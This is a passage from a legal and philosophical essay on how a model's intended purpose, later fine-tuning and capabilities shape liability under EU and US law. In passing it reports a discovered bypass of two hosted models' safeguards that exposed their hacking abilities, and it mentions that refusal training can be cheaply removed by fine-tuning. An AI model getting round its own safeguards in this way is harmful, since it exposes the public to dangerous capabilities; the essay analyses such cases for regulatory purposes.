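The wording about risk assessments could leave a company better off for overlooking a danger. If the company's own assessment had listed fine-tuning for sexual images as a danger, the hobbyist's change would be one that the company foresaw, so it might not count as substantial. A court might avoid this result by asking what a competent assessment would have foreseen.

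The directive's definition of control causes more trouble for open-weight developers. A modification is within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer "authorises or consents to" it. If the general permission in Apache 2.0 counts as authorisation, a developer that used this licence would remain responsible for other people's modifications and lose the usual defence that the defect arose after release. Recital 18 weighs against this reading, since a manufacturer does not consent to an added component merely by making the addition technically possible or failing to prohibit it. But a licence that expressly permits changes does more than either of these.

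The company's ban on sexual images may therefore still be useful, because it is evidence that the company never consented to the hobbyist's modification, even though the ban could not make a defective model safe.

Even then, Article 8 adds a manufacturer without releasing the original one. To escape liability, the company would have to prove that the defect probably did not exist when it released the model. If the company and a commercial modifier were both liable, the neighbour could claim the full amount from either. The modifier would have a defence if the damage came from a part of the product that the modification did not affect, but such a part is hard to identify because fine-tuning can slightly adjust every weight in a model.

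If a start-up had sold the fine-tuned model, the neighbour could sue it as the manufacturer. The hobbyist gave the model away, so Article 8 does not make the hobbyist a second manufacturer. The company can still argue that the defect arose after it released the model, and if that argument succeeds, nobody is liable under the directive.

### Intended purpose in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act imposes duties before anybody is hurt, and many of them depend on what a system is for. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use its provider intends, as specified in its instructions, sales material, public statements and technical documentation. The provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. An authority therefore looks for the purpose in what the provider published and does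 not have to guess at the founder's private intentions.

"Reasonably foreseeable misuse" is use that departs from the intended purpose but may result from foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. Unlike the liability directive's recitals, this definition does not require the behaviour to be lawful or reasonable.

The strictest duties, short of a ban, apply to high-risk systems, such as those that filter job applicants. Article 25 sets out three ways in which somebody else can become the provider of such a system:

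- They put their own name or trademark on it.
- They substantially modify it, and it remains high-risk.
- They change the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

A company can become a provider in the last of these ways without changing any weights. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, gives the example of a company that licenses a general chat system and uses it to build a tool that ranks job applicants from their CVs. Using the chat system for recruitment is enough to make the company the provider of a high-risk system. The Centre on Regulation in Europe published the paper in a series that received support or input from members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft.

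Other cases are less clear. In one of Schnurr's variants, human resources staff rank the applicants themselves but ask the chat system to summarise the CVs and compare skills. In another, an AI agent with access to a company's systems starts doing high-risk work that nobody assigned it. Unlike a recruitment product that has passed an assessment, a general-purpose system usually has no defined purpose against which to measure later changes.

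Employers could also become providers by accident. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden* describes a hypothetical case in which Microsoft forbids the use of Copilot, its AI assistant, to filter job applications, but somebody at another company does so anyway. A lawyer quoted in the article calls the rule a potential "massive time bomb" for companies that do not realise they have become providers.

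### What a written exclusion achieves

Once somebody else becomes the provider, the first provider is no longer responsible under the act for that particular system, but it normally has to help the new provider. Amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 kept the three routes and specified this help. According to the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 25* page, the help includes technical documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and access for testing.

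The first provider owes none of this if it has "clearly specified" that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Here a sentence about purpose has a direct legal effect. It does not prevent the change or excuse the person who makes it, but it frees the first provider from helping. The result is awkward for safety, because a modifier who ignores the exclusion has to meet the same requirements with less information. (Read literally, the exclusion also switches off the rule that releases the first provider. Lawmakers probably did not intend this, since the same sentence goes on to mention only the duty to help.)

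A provider cannot safely rely on its terms of service alone to exclude high-risk uses. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, cover systems that providers present as useful for almost anything. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) quotes a passage about providers that do "not consistently limit" a system's application or exclude high-risk uses. According to Open Legal Blog Archive's *High risk AI system guidance published* (2026), the intended purpose is then deemed to include high-risk uses. Another law firm, Freshfields, reads the draft as meaning that an exclusion in the terms of service is not enough by itself. The provider's instructions, advertising and technical documents must also describe the intended use.

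This is a sensible answer to contradictory statements like those about Stable Diffusion. It gives developers a reason to make their documents consistent before release, when people can still act on them. The duties for uses such as recruitment start on 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an unofficial guide.

Article 25 does not cover the hobbyist, because making sexual images is not on the list of high-risk uses. The 2026 amendments address such images through a ban that grew out of the proposal the European Parliament backed in March and applies from 2 December 2026. The final text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), forbids providers to supply a system whose intended purpose is to make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. It also forbids them to supply a system that lacks reasonable safeguards if such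 images are a foreseeable and reproducible result "without requiring significant technical modification".

The hobbyist's version clearly has the forbidden purpose, but the rule about placing systems on the market covers only commercial supply and may not apply to someone who gives a model away. The company's position depends on how "significant" is interpreted. Fine-tuning with 10^19 FLOP takes little compute but may change the model's behaviour a great deal, and the amendments do not specify whether the test is the amount of work or the size of the change. If the original model produced such images from an ordinary request, the company could not rely on the hobbyist's work to avoid responsibility.

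Recital 12 of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lists data cleaning and refusal training among the possible safeguards. It adds that a provider's obligations after someone bypasses them depend partly on how the provider released the system, and it mentions open-source releases. This is more lenient towards open-weight developers than a rule that gave no credit for safeguards users can train away.

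### The one-third test

A file of weights is a model, which is only one part of an AI system. The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. Their providers must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. In July 2025 the European Commission issued guidelines on when someone who modifies a model takes on these duties.

Under the guidelines, a model is presumed to be general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Someone who modifies a model becomes a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. The European Commission expects this to happen only in exceptional cases. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

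In the invented case, the threshold is a third of the original 10^24 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^23. The hobbyist used 10^19 FLOP and would have needed roughly 33,000 times as much to reach it. The threshold is also more than three times the amount at which the Commission would presume that a model trained from scratch is general-purpose.

Modifiers often do not know how much compute the original developer used. If they cannot reasonably find out or estimate it, they can instead use the fixed thresholds listed in the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025). The threshold is a third of 10^23 FLOP for most general-purpose models and a third of 10^25 FLOP for those with systemic risk, meaning the most capable ones. The hobbyist would still fall short of the lower threshold by a factor of about 3,300.

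Crossing the threshold would have helped the neighbour little anyway. For a model without systemic risk, a modifier only has to document the changes and the new training data and cover them in a copyright policy. A hobbyist could do all this and still publish a model for making abusive images. Someone who makes a large enough change to a model with systemic risk has much heavier duties, and must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and notify the Commission.

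Under the guidelines, a developer's statement about where people may use a model can also determine who has the provider's duties. If a developer releases a model outside the EU and somebody builds it into a product for the EU market, the developer normally counts as the model's provider. But if the developer has explicitly excluded use in the EU, the person who built the product becomes the provider and takes on those duties, even if they changed none of the weights.

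The wording of a licence can also cost a developer the act's open-source exemption. Developers of models without systemic risk who qualify do not have to prepare technical documentation for the authorities or for companies that build on the model. According to the Future of Life Institute, the following terms disqualify a licence:

- a limit to research or non-commercial use
- a ban on redistribution
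- a cap on the number of users
- an obligation to buy a commercial licence for certain uses.

Under the guidelines, a developer may still require credit, or require people to share the model on similar terms. It may also restrict high-risk uses, for example to protect public safety, if the restrictions are proportionate and non-discriminatory. The company's ban on sexual images would probably be acceptable, but its general limit to creative and research use might not be. Llama's special terms for products with more than 700 million monthly users look like a disqualifying cap. The guidelines are more tolerant than the Open Source Definition, but they favour restrictions that protect the public over those that protect the developer's business.

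### Cheap changes and large risks

The Commission has a good reason for its high threshold. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) noted in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* that Hugging Face hosted over 900,000 models, many of them apparently modified versions of others. If every modifier had a provider's duties, a student who trained a model to use Welsh would have to complete the same paperwork as a technology company.

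But compute is a poor measure of how much a modification changes the risk. Williams and colleagues cite research by Davidson and others on ways to improve a finished model, such as fine-tuning it or teaching it to use a search engine. Most of the techniques improved test results more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and many improved them more than a twentyfold increase would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

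For the company's model, 1% of the original compute would be 10^22 FLOP. A modifier who spent that much might make the model perform on some tasks as if its training had taken more than 5 × 10^24 FLOP. The modifier would still need to use about 33 times as much compute to count as a provider. Removing refusals can take even less compute, and it can greatly increase the danger without improving the model's abilities.

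There was little proof of harm in 2025. Williams and colleagues found verifiable cases "surprisingly scarce", perhaps because it is hard to trace an injury to a particular modification. Casper and colleagues' later findings on synthetic child abuse images suggest that, at least for images, cases seemed scarce partly because evidence was lacking.

Williams and colleagues compare three responses. Governments could regulate modifiers directly, for example by making some of them test for new dangerous abilities and report incidents. They could require the original developers to reduce the risks from modification. Or they could publish voluntary guidance and clarify how existing tort law applies to modifiers, without passing new rules.

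The paper recommends starting with guidance for both original developers and modifiers. If governments regulate the original developers, those rules should also cover the risks of modification. It also says governments should then watch what modifiers do and impose targeted duties on those who can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

This is more plausible than making the modifier solely responsible. The original developers are fewer, richer and easier to find, and they can act before the weights are public. But one of the paper's suggestions, that developers limit what others may modify, works mainly for closed models, because a company that sells fine-tuning through an API can inspect and reject training examples. An open-weight developer can only make choices before release. Direct duties would work best for modifiers with a business to protect, since an anonymous hobbyist willing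 to help people abuse their neighbours is unlikely to file an incident report.

### How California nearly divided the duties

California came close to putting more of this burden on original developers. In August 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, Senator Scott Wiener's bill on catastrophic risks from AI. It covered models whose training took more than 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, test for dangerous abilities and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass-casualty attacks or cyberattacks that cause at least $500 million in damage.

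Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have become the developer of a new covered model. For the smallest covered models, that compute threshold was 30% of the original training compute, close to the European Commission's later threshold of a third.

The two schemes differ more in how they treat modifications below the threshold. Under the Commission's guidelines, those who make such modifications do not take on a provider's duties, and the original provider's documentation does not have to cover their changes. Under SB 1047, the original developer would have had to take reasonable care that neither its model nor modified copies posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Its safety plan would also have had to explain how its tests took account of later modifications. The bill made one allowance for open weights by requiring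 developers to be able to shut down only the copies they still controlled.

Many supporters of open models objected that this made developers responsible for what strangers did. The bill's defenders could reply that a developer can fine-tune its own model before release to see how dangerous others could make it, while no authority can check everyone who downloads it. The developer's duty was also limited to reasonable care, so it would not automatically have been liable for whatever people did after modifying its model.

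The bill would not have covered the company in the invented case, because its model used a hundredth of the minimum compute. It also would not have covered an injury to a single person. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it applied only to the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be equally dangerous, and that its rules did not depend on whether a system was used in a high-risk setting.

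## Fifth view: what a model can do matters more than what it was for

SB 1047 based a developer's duties on the compute and cost of training, regardless of the model's intended purpose. Supporters of this view approve of that approach, though many would prefer a better measure than compute. A model's weights can do the same things whether an artist or a blackmailer runs them, so supporters think the rules should depend on what the model can do.

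Export control is the branch of law closest to this view. It covers dual-use items, which are goods, software or knowledge with both civilian and military (or otherwise dangerous) uses. Almost any buyer can give a harmless reason for wanting such an item, so officials cannot rely on that reason alone. They still consider purpose, though, and export law separates the developer's purpose from the recipient's.

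### The case for objective features

A developer can add "for research only" to a model card in a minute, and it is hard to check whether the developer meant it. Testers can much more easily check whether a model writes working attack code or makes sexual images of a named person, and if they disagree, they can run the test again.

Model files can also be stolen or passed on. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs the dual-use rules, addressed this in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It argued that exporting an advanced model to any country increases the risk of theft or diversion, even if the recipient is a vetted company in an allied country. Even if the recipient's purpose is sincere, officials can't use it to predict what a thief would do.

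This view needs two qualifications. First, what a model can do depends partly on who has it, since advice on growing a virus is more dangerous in the hands of someone with a laboratory. Second, an authority that tested only the released version of the company's image model might find it harmless and miss what the hobbyist could make of it, so a rule based on capability should consider what a model can do after cheap modification.

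### Purpose in US export law

The United States has separate export rules for arms and for dual-use items. The State Department's arms rules give little weight to how the recipient plans to use an item. According to the text on CustomsMobile, which reproduces US regulations, the intended use of an article after export "by itself, is not a factor" in whether the rules cover it. For example, an exporter who sends a missile part to a museum still needs permission.

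The wording was even firmer in the Code of Federal Regulations (1999), which described the intended use after export as "not relevant". But the same passage allowed officials to classify an article as military if somebody had designed, adapted or modified it for a military application. The developer's purpose could therefore matter even though the user's did not.

The dual-use rules work mainly through a list. Many entries define items by technical features, such as a valve's size and metal, regardless of purpose. Other entries cover items "specially designed" for something, a term the Bureau of Industry and Security defines in two steps.

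In the first step, an item counts as specially designed if its development gave it properties "peculiarly responsible" for the performance or function on the list. Parts, accessories and software also count if they are for use with a listed item. The Bureau's example is a garage door opener. The list covers equipment specially designed to set off explosives electrically. An ordinary opener doesn't qualify, even though someone could wire one to a bomb, because it has a short range and fairly simple encoding. A device with a longer range, better encoding and signals specific to blasting caps would qualify.

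The garage door opener example suits a purpose-built fine-tune better than a general-purpose model. An opener works poorly as a detonator, but a large general model may do a specialised job as well as a model trained only for that job.

The second step exempts some parts, accessories and software. One exemption covers items developed for general use, without knowledge that they were for a particular product or type of product. The developer has to prove this with documents from the time of development, such as design papers, marketing plans or contracts, so a press statement made after an injury would not be enough.

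The US exemption is one of the few rules under which having no particular purpose helps a developer, who does better if its early plans describe software for everybody. Under the EU's product liability directive, by contrast, a narrow stated purpose made it easier to argue that a modifier had created something new.

Another exemption ignores the developer's purpose. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Specially Designed FAQs* (2014), a component developed for a more tightly controlled item no longer counts as specially designed once it is also used in an ordinary product in production, such as a pick-up truck. This applies "regardless of the original design intent". Screws and bolts are also exempt, whatever they were developed for.

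Even an item that is not on the list may need a licence because of who wants it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)* requires an exporter to get a licence if it knows that an item is intended, even partly, for military intelligence in China, Russia or certain other countries. The Bureau refuses these licences by default. It can also tell a particular company that its exports need a licence because the risk of diversion is too high. These rules concern the recipient's purpose, but they take effect when the exporter knows of that purpose or the government warns the exporter.

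### The EU's rules and the Chemical Weapons Convention

The EU combines a list with a catch-all in the same way. Under Regulation (EU) 2021/821, exporters need authorisation for everything in Annex I, a technical list drawn from international agreements. Article 4 extends the requirement to unlisted dual-use items if an authority informs the exporter that the items are or may be intended for certain uses, including chemical, biological or nuclear weapons and military uses in countries under an arms embargo. An exporter that knows of such a use must tell the authority, which then decides whether to require authorisation.

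Article 5 has a similar rule for surveillance tools that the recipient may intend to use for repression or serious violations of human rights. It applies only to items specially designed for covert surveillance, so the designer's purpose matters as well as the recipient's.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, defines chemical weapons largely by purpose. Under Article II, any toxic chemical is a chemical weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or protection against chemical weapons. The type and quantity must also fit that purpose. The treaty's lists of chemicals mainly determine what countries must declare and open to inspection. Chlorine is not listed, but a shell filled with it to poison soldiers is a chemical weapon, while a tank of chlorine at a waterworks is not.

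The drafters had good reason to choose this test, since a fixed list would have missed new poisons and made ordinary chemistry difficult. But the test depends on inspectors, who can visit a factory and compare its stocks with what it claims to make. Nobody can compare quantities of model weights this way, because one copy is enough for any purpose.

Across these laws, whose purpose counts depends on what an official has to decide:

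| Decision | Whose purpose counts |
|---|---|
| Does an item meet a technical threshold on a list? | Nobody's |
| Is it "specially designed" under the US dual-use rules? | Sometimes the developer's, if documents from the time prove it; otherwise the item's features decide |
| Does an unlisted item need a licence anyway? | The recipient's, so far as the exporter knows it or the government has warned of it |
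| Is a toxic chemical a weapon? | That of whoever makes or holds it |

A sentence in a model card is at most supporting evidence for the second decision, and it has almost no bearing on the others.

### Why publication usually ends control

All the US dual-use rules above have a large gap for open-weight models. Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, they do not apply to unclassified technology or software that somebody has made available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", and posting it on a public website is enough to qualify.

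Oddly, a company may need a licence to send a file privately to one military intelligence agency, but not to give the same file to everyone, including that agency. There are still sensible reasons to exempt publication. Scientists need to publish without asking permission, and officials have no particular recipient to assess. Once a file is public, a licence requirement would mostly burden law-abiding people.

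However, it matters when the technology becomes public. An official answer in the Code of Federal Regulations (2001) explained that a US researcher could send a paper to a foreign publisher without a licence, because the rules did not cover technology that the transaction itself made public. British guidance is stricter. HEECA, an association of university export-control staff, warns in *When are items “decontrolled”?* (2022) that intending to publish is not enough, and that sending controlled technology abroad before publication may break the law. The EU's list has a similar exemption for information in the public domain.

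A developer that releases a controlled model in stages could therefore need a licence for the early stages, because weights shared only with selected partners are not published. The French consultancy inno3 likewise says a model is in principle outside the US rules only if it is complete, freely accessible and free of prior access controls.

Use restrictions in a licence may also keep a model's weights from counting as "published", in which case the dual-use rules would still apply. A licence like BigCode's lets people share a model only if they pass on the list of forbidden uses, which could count as a restriction on dissemination. A court or the Bureau might reasonably reject this reading, because anybody can still get the file and share it. But Apache 2.0 is safer on this point than a licence with use restrictions meant to prevent harm.

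Lawmakers can also keep controls on a file after it is published. The US exemption does not cover some encryption software, or files that are ready to load into a machine to make a gun. A gun file is more like a set of weights than a scientific paper is, since a machine can use it directly without anybody understanding it. The arms rules are also stricter. According to Centre Law Group's *Publication is not a Panacea*, they exempt information only if somebody publishes it in an approved way or with the State Department's explicit permission.

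### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Bureau first tried to control model weights themselves in January 2025. The Diffusion Rule set new limits on advanced chips and created a list entry, 4E091, for the weights of closed models that took more than 10^26 FLOP to train. According to Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, nobody could export these weights to countries under an arms embargo, such as China. Elsewhere, only companies headquartered in the United States or 18 allied countries could store them, and only in data centres that met strict security standards.

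In the text that AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) reproduces, the rule also covered large models that foreign companies trained abroad on controlled American chips. It expressly included fine-tuned or compressed foreign versions, so a new owner could not avoid the rule by giving a closed model a new purpose.

Open weights were exempt because the dual-use rules do not apply to published software and technology. A section on security at approved data centres added that nothing in it should prevent the "intentional publication of model weights, data, or code".

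According to the National Law Review, a modified open model could lose the exemption if the compute used to modify it reached 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP or 25% of the compute used to train the most advanced open model, whichever was higher. The hobbyist would have needed 2.5 million times as much compute to reach even the lower figure. A modified model would presumably be exempt again if its developer published it, so the limit mainly affected companies that kept their versions private.

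The main threshold could also rise, because the rule did not control any closed model that took less compute to train than the most advanced published one. If somebody published a model trained with 4 × 10^26 FLOP, closed models below that figure would no longer need a licence. This fits the fifth view, because there is little point in guarding an ability that anyone can download. But it let whoever published the most advanced model weaken the controls on every other developer.

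Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. Two days earlier, the Trump administration's Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to replace it. On 12 May 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found in its decision *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* that the Diffusion Rule "remains legally in effect", although people often describe it as repealed. GAO also found that the refusal to enforce it was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress. Commerce had argued that it was only using its discretion.

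The decision did not restart enforcement. According to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), Commerce had not formally withdrawn the rule as of July 2026 but planned to do so by the end of September. The dispute hardly matters for open weights, because even a fully enforced rule would exempt them, except for heavily retrained private versions.

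### The Anthropic letters of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, Commerce acted far more directly against two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that another US company had told officials about a way round the models' safeguards that gave access to their full hacking abilities, such as finding unknown software flaws and writing code to exploit them. Commerce then sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use the models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone.

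The letter shows how control by capability can work in practice. Commerce's restriction applied regardless of Anthropic's purpose for the models or the purposes of the foreign users, most of whom presumably wanted help with ordinary work. Yet one of its two legal grounds was § 744.22, a rule about certain recipients' purposes, namely military intelligence in particular countries. Mayer Brown calls the rule's use for a worldwide requirement unprecedented.

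The other ground was a power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to put interim controls on emerging technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* casts doubt on whether either ground was sufficient. A user who sends a question to a hosted model never receives the weights, and the Bureau had said earlier that potential access to a technology does not by itself count as a release. A customer sued on 23 June. On 26 June, Commerce exempted some trusted partners from the requirement for Mythos, and on 30 June it withdrew the requirement for both models, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

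None of this applied to open weights. The letters named two hosted models, and § 744.22 covers only items subject to the dual-use rules, which don't apply to published software. Commerce might be able to send a similar letter to a developer that was about to publish, but after publication it would be too late. According to the Harvard essay, access to weights is probably a release of technology, so in that respect the legal case for a letter before publication would be stronger than the case against Anthropic was.

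Later policy moved further from controlling open models. In August 2026 the White House finished a voluntary scheme to review advanced models' hacking abilities before release. It did not publish the scheme, but Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* reports that it covers only closed models. Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* reported that a year earlier the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had said America should offer the best open models for others to build on, and should export them.

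### Chinese open-weight models

Tech Brew links the August decision to a dispute in Washington over Chinese open models, which are cheap and increasingly capable. Export controls are poorly suited to this problem because they mainly govern what leaves a country, and Chinese models come in from abroad. Under the Diffusion Rule, even a Chinese model trained on American chips would have been exempt once its developer published it.

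A restriction on using Chinese models in the United States would need a different legal basis. One candidate is Executive Order 13873, which deals with foreign adversaries' technology and which the Harvard essay describes as aimed at imports. Such a rule would depend on where a model came from, not on its capability or its developer's purpose. It would also bind American users and hosting platforms rather than the developer in China. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, described a policy of competition instead, telling an interviewer that the administration was very interested in building US open-source models and wanted the whole world to prefer them.

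### Is compute a good measure of danger?

The most obvious objection to the Diffusion Rule's threshold is that training compute does not measure danger directly. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* reports that the Bureau considered compute a reasonable proxy for a model's performance. But one of the Bureau's examples of a threat was a model trained on chemical or biological data, which might help non-experts make weapons. Its danger would come largely from the training data, and it could be trained with far less than 10^26 FLOP. The company's image model is also far below the threshold, though it could still ruin the neighbour's life.

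Williams and colleagues pointed out that some improvements also add to a model's abilities without adding much compute. A fixed compute threshold gets less accurate as developers learn to train more efficiently.

Defenders of compute thresholds can reply that a developer knows before training starts roughly how much compute it will use, and that few companies can afford 10^26 FLOP. An authority could use compute only to decide which models to test, much as the EU uses it to presume that a model is general-purpose or has systemic risk. It would still need another way to find small, specialised models.

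Testing abilities directly would be more accurate, but the Anthropic letters suggest how it can go wrong. Commerce acted on a report about what the models could do, in a confidential letter to one company, without published criteria that other developers could follow. Mayer Brown suggests that the Bureau could instead define technical parameters and publish them. That would be fairer, but a list entry for an ability such as "finds serious software flaws" is hard to write because ordinary security researchers want the same ability.

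### Free speech

A licence requirement for publishing weights would probably face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech in the United States. According to the Harvard essay, the publication exemption partly reflects First Amendment values.

Courts considered a similar problem when the government restricted encryption software in the 1990s. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), the Ninth Circuit held that requiring a licence before a mathematician could post encryption source code was an unconstitutional prior restraint (a restriction on speech before it happens). The court later withdrew the opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court agreed that source code is protected speech but held that what the code does also matters.

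Weights are a weaker case than source code. Programmers write source code partly to show other people their ideas, and the *Bernstein* opinion was careful not to extend its reasoning to code that only machines read. Researchers do study weights, but most people download them to run them. There is also some tension with copyright. If a court refused to protect weights because no human wrote them, a developer might find it harder to persuade the same court that they were its speech. (The two areas of law have different tests, so the developer could lose one argument and win the other.)

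In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit upheld an order against a website that had posted a program for unlocking DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did. The government could defend a control on weights in the same way. A narrow rule for models that have shown a specific, serious danger would be easier to defend than a compute threshold. Courts usually uphold such laws only if they don't restrict much more speech than necessary, and a high-compute model may be harmless.

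### Releases from other countries

Even a lawful and accurate control would not bind a developer in another country. According to Jenner & Block, seven Republican senators warned the Commerce Department in April 2025 that the Diffusion Rule would encourage other countries to turn to "unregulated, cheap" Chinese substitutes. The problem is worse for open weights, because if an American company withholds a model and a Chinese company publishes an equally dangerous one, the American company loses its users and the world is no safer.

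Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* gives a related reason for the exemption, that nobody can practically contain a model after publication. This is a good argument against controlling models already released, but a much weaker one against checking new models before release, when containment is still possible.

Supporters of control can also argue that delay is useful. If a model can find flaws in hospital software, a few months may be enough to fix many of them before everyone has the model. The Diffusion Rule's moving threshold already addressed part of the objection by releasing abilities from control once somebody had published them. But it cannot help a government that holds back its own developers while foreign ones keep publishing at the frontier. Solving that problem would take an agreement between countries, especially the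 United States and China.

### A military institute downloads the model

Suppose the company in the invented case is American, and a Chinese military intelligence institute downloads its image model and fine-tunes it to find warships in satellite photographs. The licence allows only creative and research use, but the institute ignores it, much as Chinese military researchers ignored Meta's ban on military uses of Llama.

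If the company had sold the file privately to the institute and known who the buyer was, § 744.22 would have required a licence, which the Bureau would probably have refused. But the company posted the file publicly, so the rule does not apply, even if the institute announced its plans in advance. The institute's purpose is the kind that the end-use rules are meant to catch, and the company stated a contrary purpose in writing, but neither purpose matters under these rules once the file is public.

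The company's licence could change this only to the company's disadvantage. If the duty to pass on the restrictions means that the weights are not "published", the company may have exported a controlled item to the institute without an export licence. It would then be worse off than a company that had allowed military use under Apache 2.0.

The exemption covers the published weights, not everything the company might do for the institute. The company would need a licence to send the institute an unpublished version fine-tuned to recognise warships. The Bureau of Industry and Security also bars Americans from giving some kinds of support to military intelligence in these countries, so an engineer who answered the institute's questions about fine-tuning could break the law even though the original weights were exempt.

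Which section applies also depends on the recipient. If the institute did ordinary military research and no intelligence work, a different section would apply. For China, that section covers only certain listed items, but for Russia it covers everything subject to the dual-use rules. It would not cover published weights in either case.

A European company's position is slightly less certain. Posting a file for people outside the EU can count as an export, and the public-domain exemption appears in the notes to Annex I, so it may not also limit the catch-all in Article 4. If an authority warned the company that an institute in an embargoed country meant to build the model into a weapon, the company might need authorisation to keep offering the model there. It could block downloads from that country, but the institute could get the file from anyone else who already had it.

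## Does a general-purpose model have a purpose at all?

In the last example, a military institute turned an image model for artists and researchers into a tool for finding warships. The company could say this departed from the model's purpose, and the institute could reply that a model able to handle almost any picture never had a purpose.

Two of the rules discussed in earlier sections are hard to apply without knowing a model's original purpose. Under the EU's product liability directive, courts measure a modification partly against the product's original purpose. Under the AI Act, a company can take on a provider's duties by giving a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose.

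Philosophers have a similar dispute about artefacts, which are objects that people make deliberately, such as hammers and telephones. They mostly trace an artefact's function to its maker's intention, to a plan that designers pass on to users, or to a history of people using and copying it. Three kinds of model bring out the differences:

- A base model comes from the first and longest stage of training, in which the developer teaches it to continue any text and little else.
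- A chat model is a base model that the developer has trained further to answer questions and refuse harmful requests.
- The hobbyist's fine-tune makes sexual images of real people. Suppose that thousands of people now copy and share it.

### What the maker had in mind

In the original version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact* (1999), Risto Hilpinen defines an artefact as an object intentionally made for a purpose. Its existence and some of its properties must depend on its maker's intention to make a certain kind of thing. The attempt must also succeed to some degree, and the maker must accept the result as a thing of that kind. Hilpinen adds that an artefact always has more properties than its maker had in mind. So a developer who sets out to make a language model, and finds that it can also plan a burglary, has still made a language model, but one with an unintended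 skill.

Thomasson (2003), in *Realism and Human Kinds*, also starts from the maker's intention but doesn't think it has to concern a function. On this account, something is a chair only if its maker had a substantive idea of what chairs are, largely shared with earlier makers, and mostly succeeded in giving the object the features included in that idea. Those features can be structural or aesthetic. A boat built just for show is still a boat, even if its maker hopes that nobody ever puts it in the water. By the same reasoning, Stable Diffusion is an image generator even if the people who wrote its model card wanted only researchers to use it.

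Thomasson denies that an artefact's actual abilities determine what kind of thing it is. A broken screwdriver can't drive screws but is still a screwdriver, and a metal snow sled shaped like a wok is not a wok, even if it would fry vegetables just as well. This view counts against trying to discover a model's purpose from its test results.

If a model's purpose is whatever its maker intends, a base model does have a purpose, but a very general one, such as predicting text well enough to be useful for many later tasks. A chat model's purpose is more specific, because its developer intends it to be an assistant that helps with most requests and refuses some. The hobbyist's version is for making sexual images as soon as the first copy exists, because its maker intended it for that.

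Hilpinen also allows for degrees of authorship. He borrows a scheme from the thirteenth-century philosopher Bonaventure, who distinguished a scribe who copies a book, a compiler who combines other people's texts, a commentator who annotates someone else's work, and an author whose own words form the main part. Someone who only uploads another copy of a model is a scribe. The hobbyist looks like a commentator, having added very little compute, but was the only source of the model's one distinctive use.

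A maker's intention does not always determine what a thing is for. *Artifacts and the Limits of Agentive Authority* (Koslicki, 2023) discusses a story that Alexander Graham Bell first meant the telephone as an aid for people with hearing loss. Almost everyone since has used it to talk at a distance, and it would be strange to insist that telephones are really hearing aids.

Defenders of the maker can reply by describing Bell's intention more generally, as converting sound into electrical signals, or by saying that the telephone has two functions. Koslicki objects that the general description misreports what Bell wanted, and that giving the telephone two functions puts it in the same category as modern hearing aids. The first objection is weaker for AI, since many developers do want a model that can do almost anything, but an intention that broad excludes hardly any use.

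Another reply, from the philosopher Simon Evnine, is that the users created a new artefact. He thinks this happens when people deliberately use something against its existing norms and the practice becomes established. One person who misused the company's model would not create anything. But if a whole forum adopted the model as its standard tool for abuse, the members might have made a second artefact without changing its weights. That would extend the fourth view to people who only use a model.

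### What users are told to do with it

Houkes and Vermaas (2009), in *Produced to Use*, give more weight to what designers communicate. Their central idea is a use plan, a series of actions with an object that leads to a goal, such as filling a coffee pot with water, adding the grounds and so on until there is a fresh cup. A person can justifiably ascribe a function to an object, relative to such a plan, under these conditions:

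- The person believes that the object has a certain capacity.
- The person believes that the plan works partly because of this capacity.
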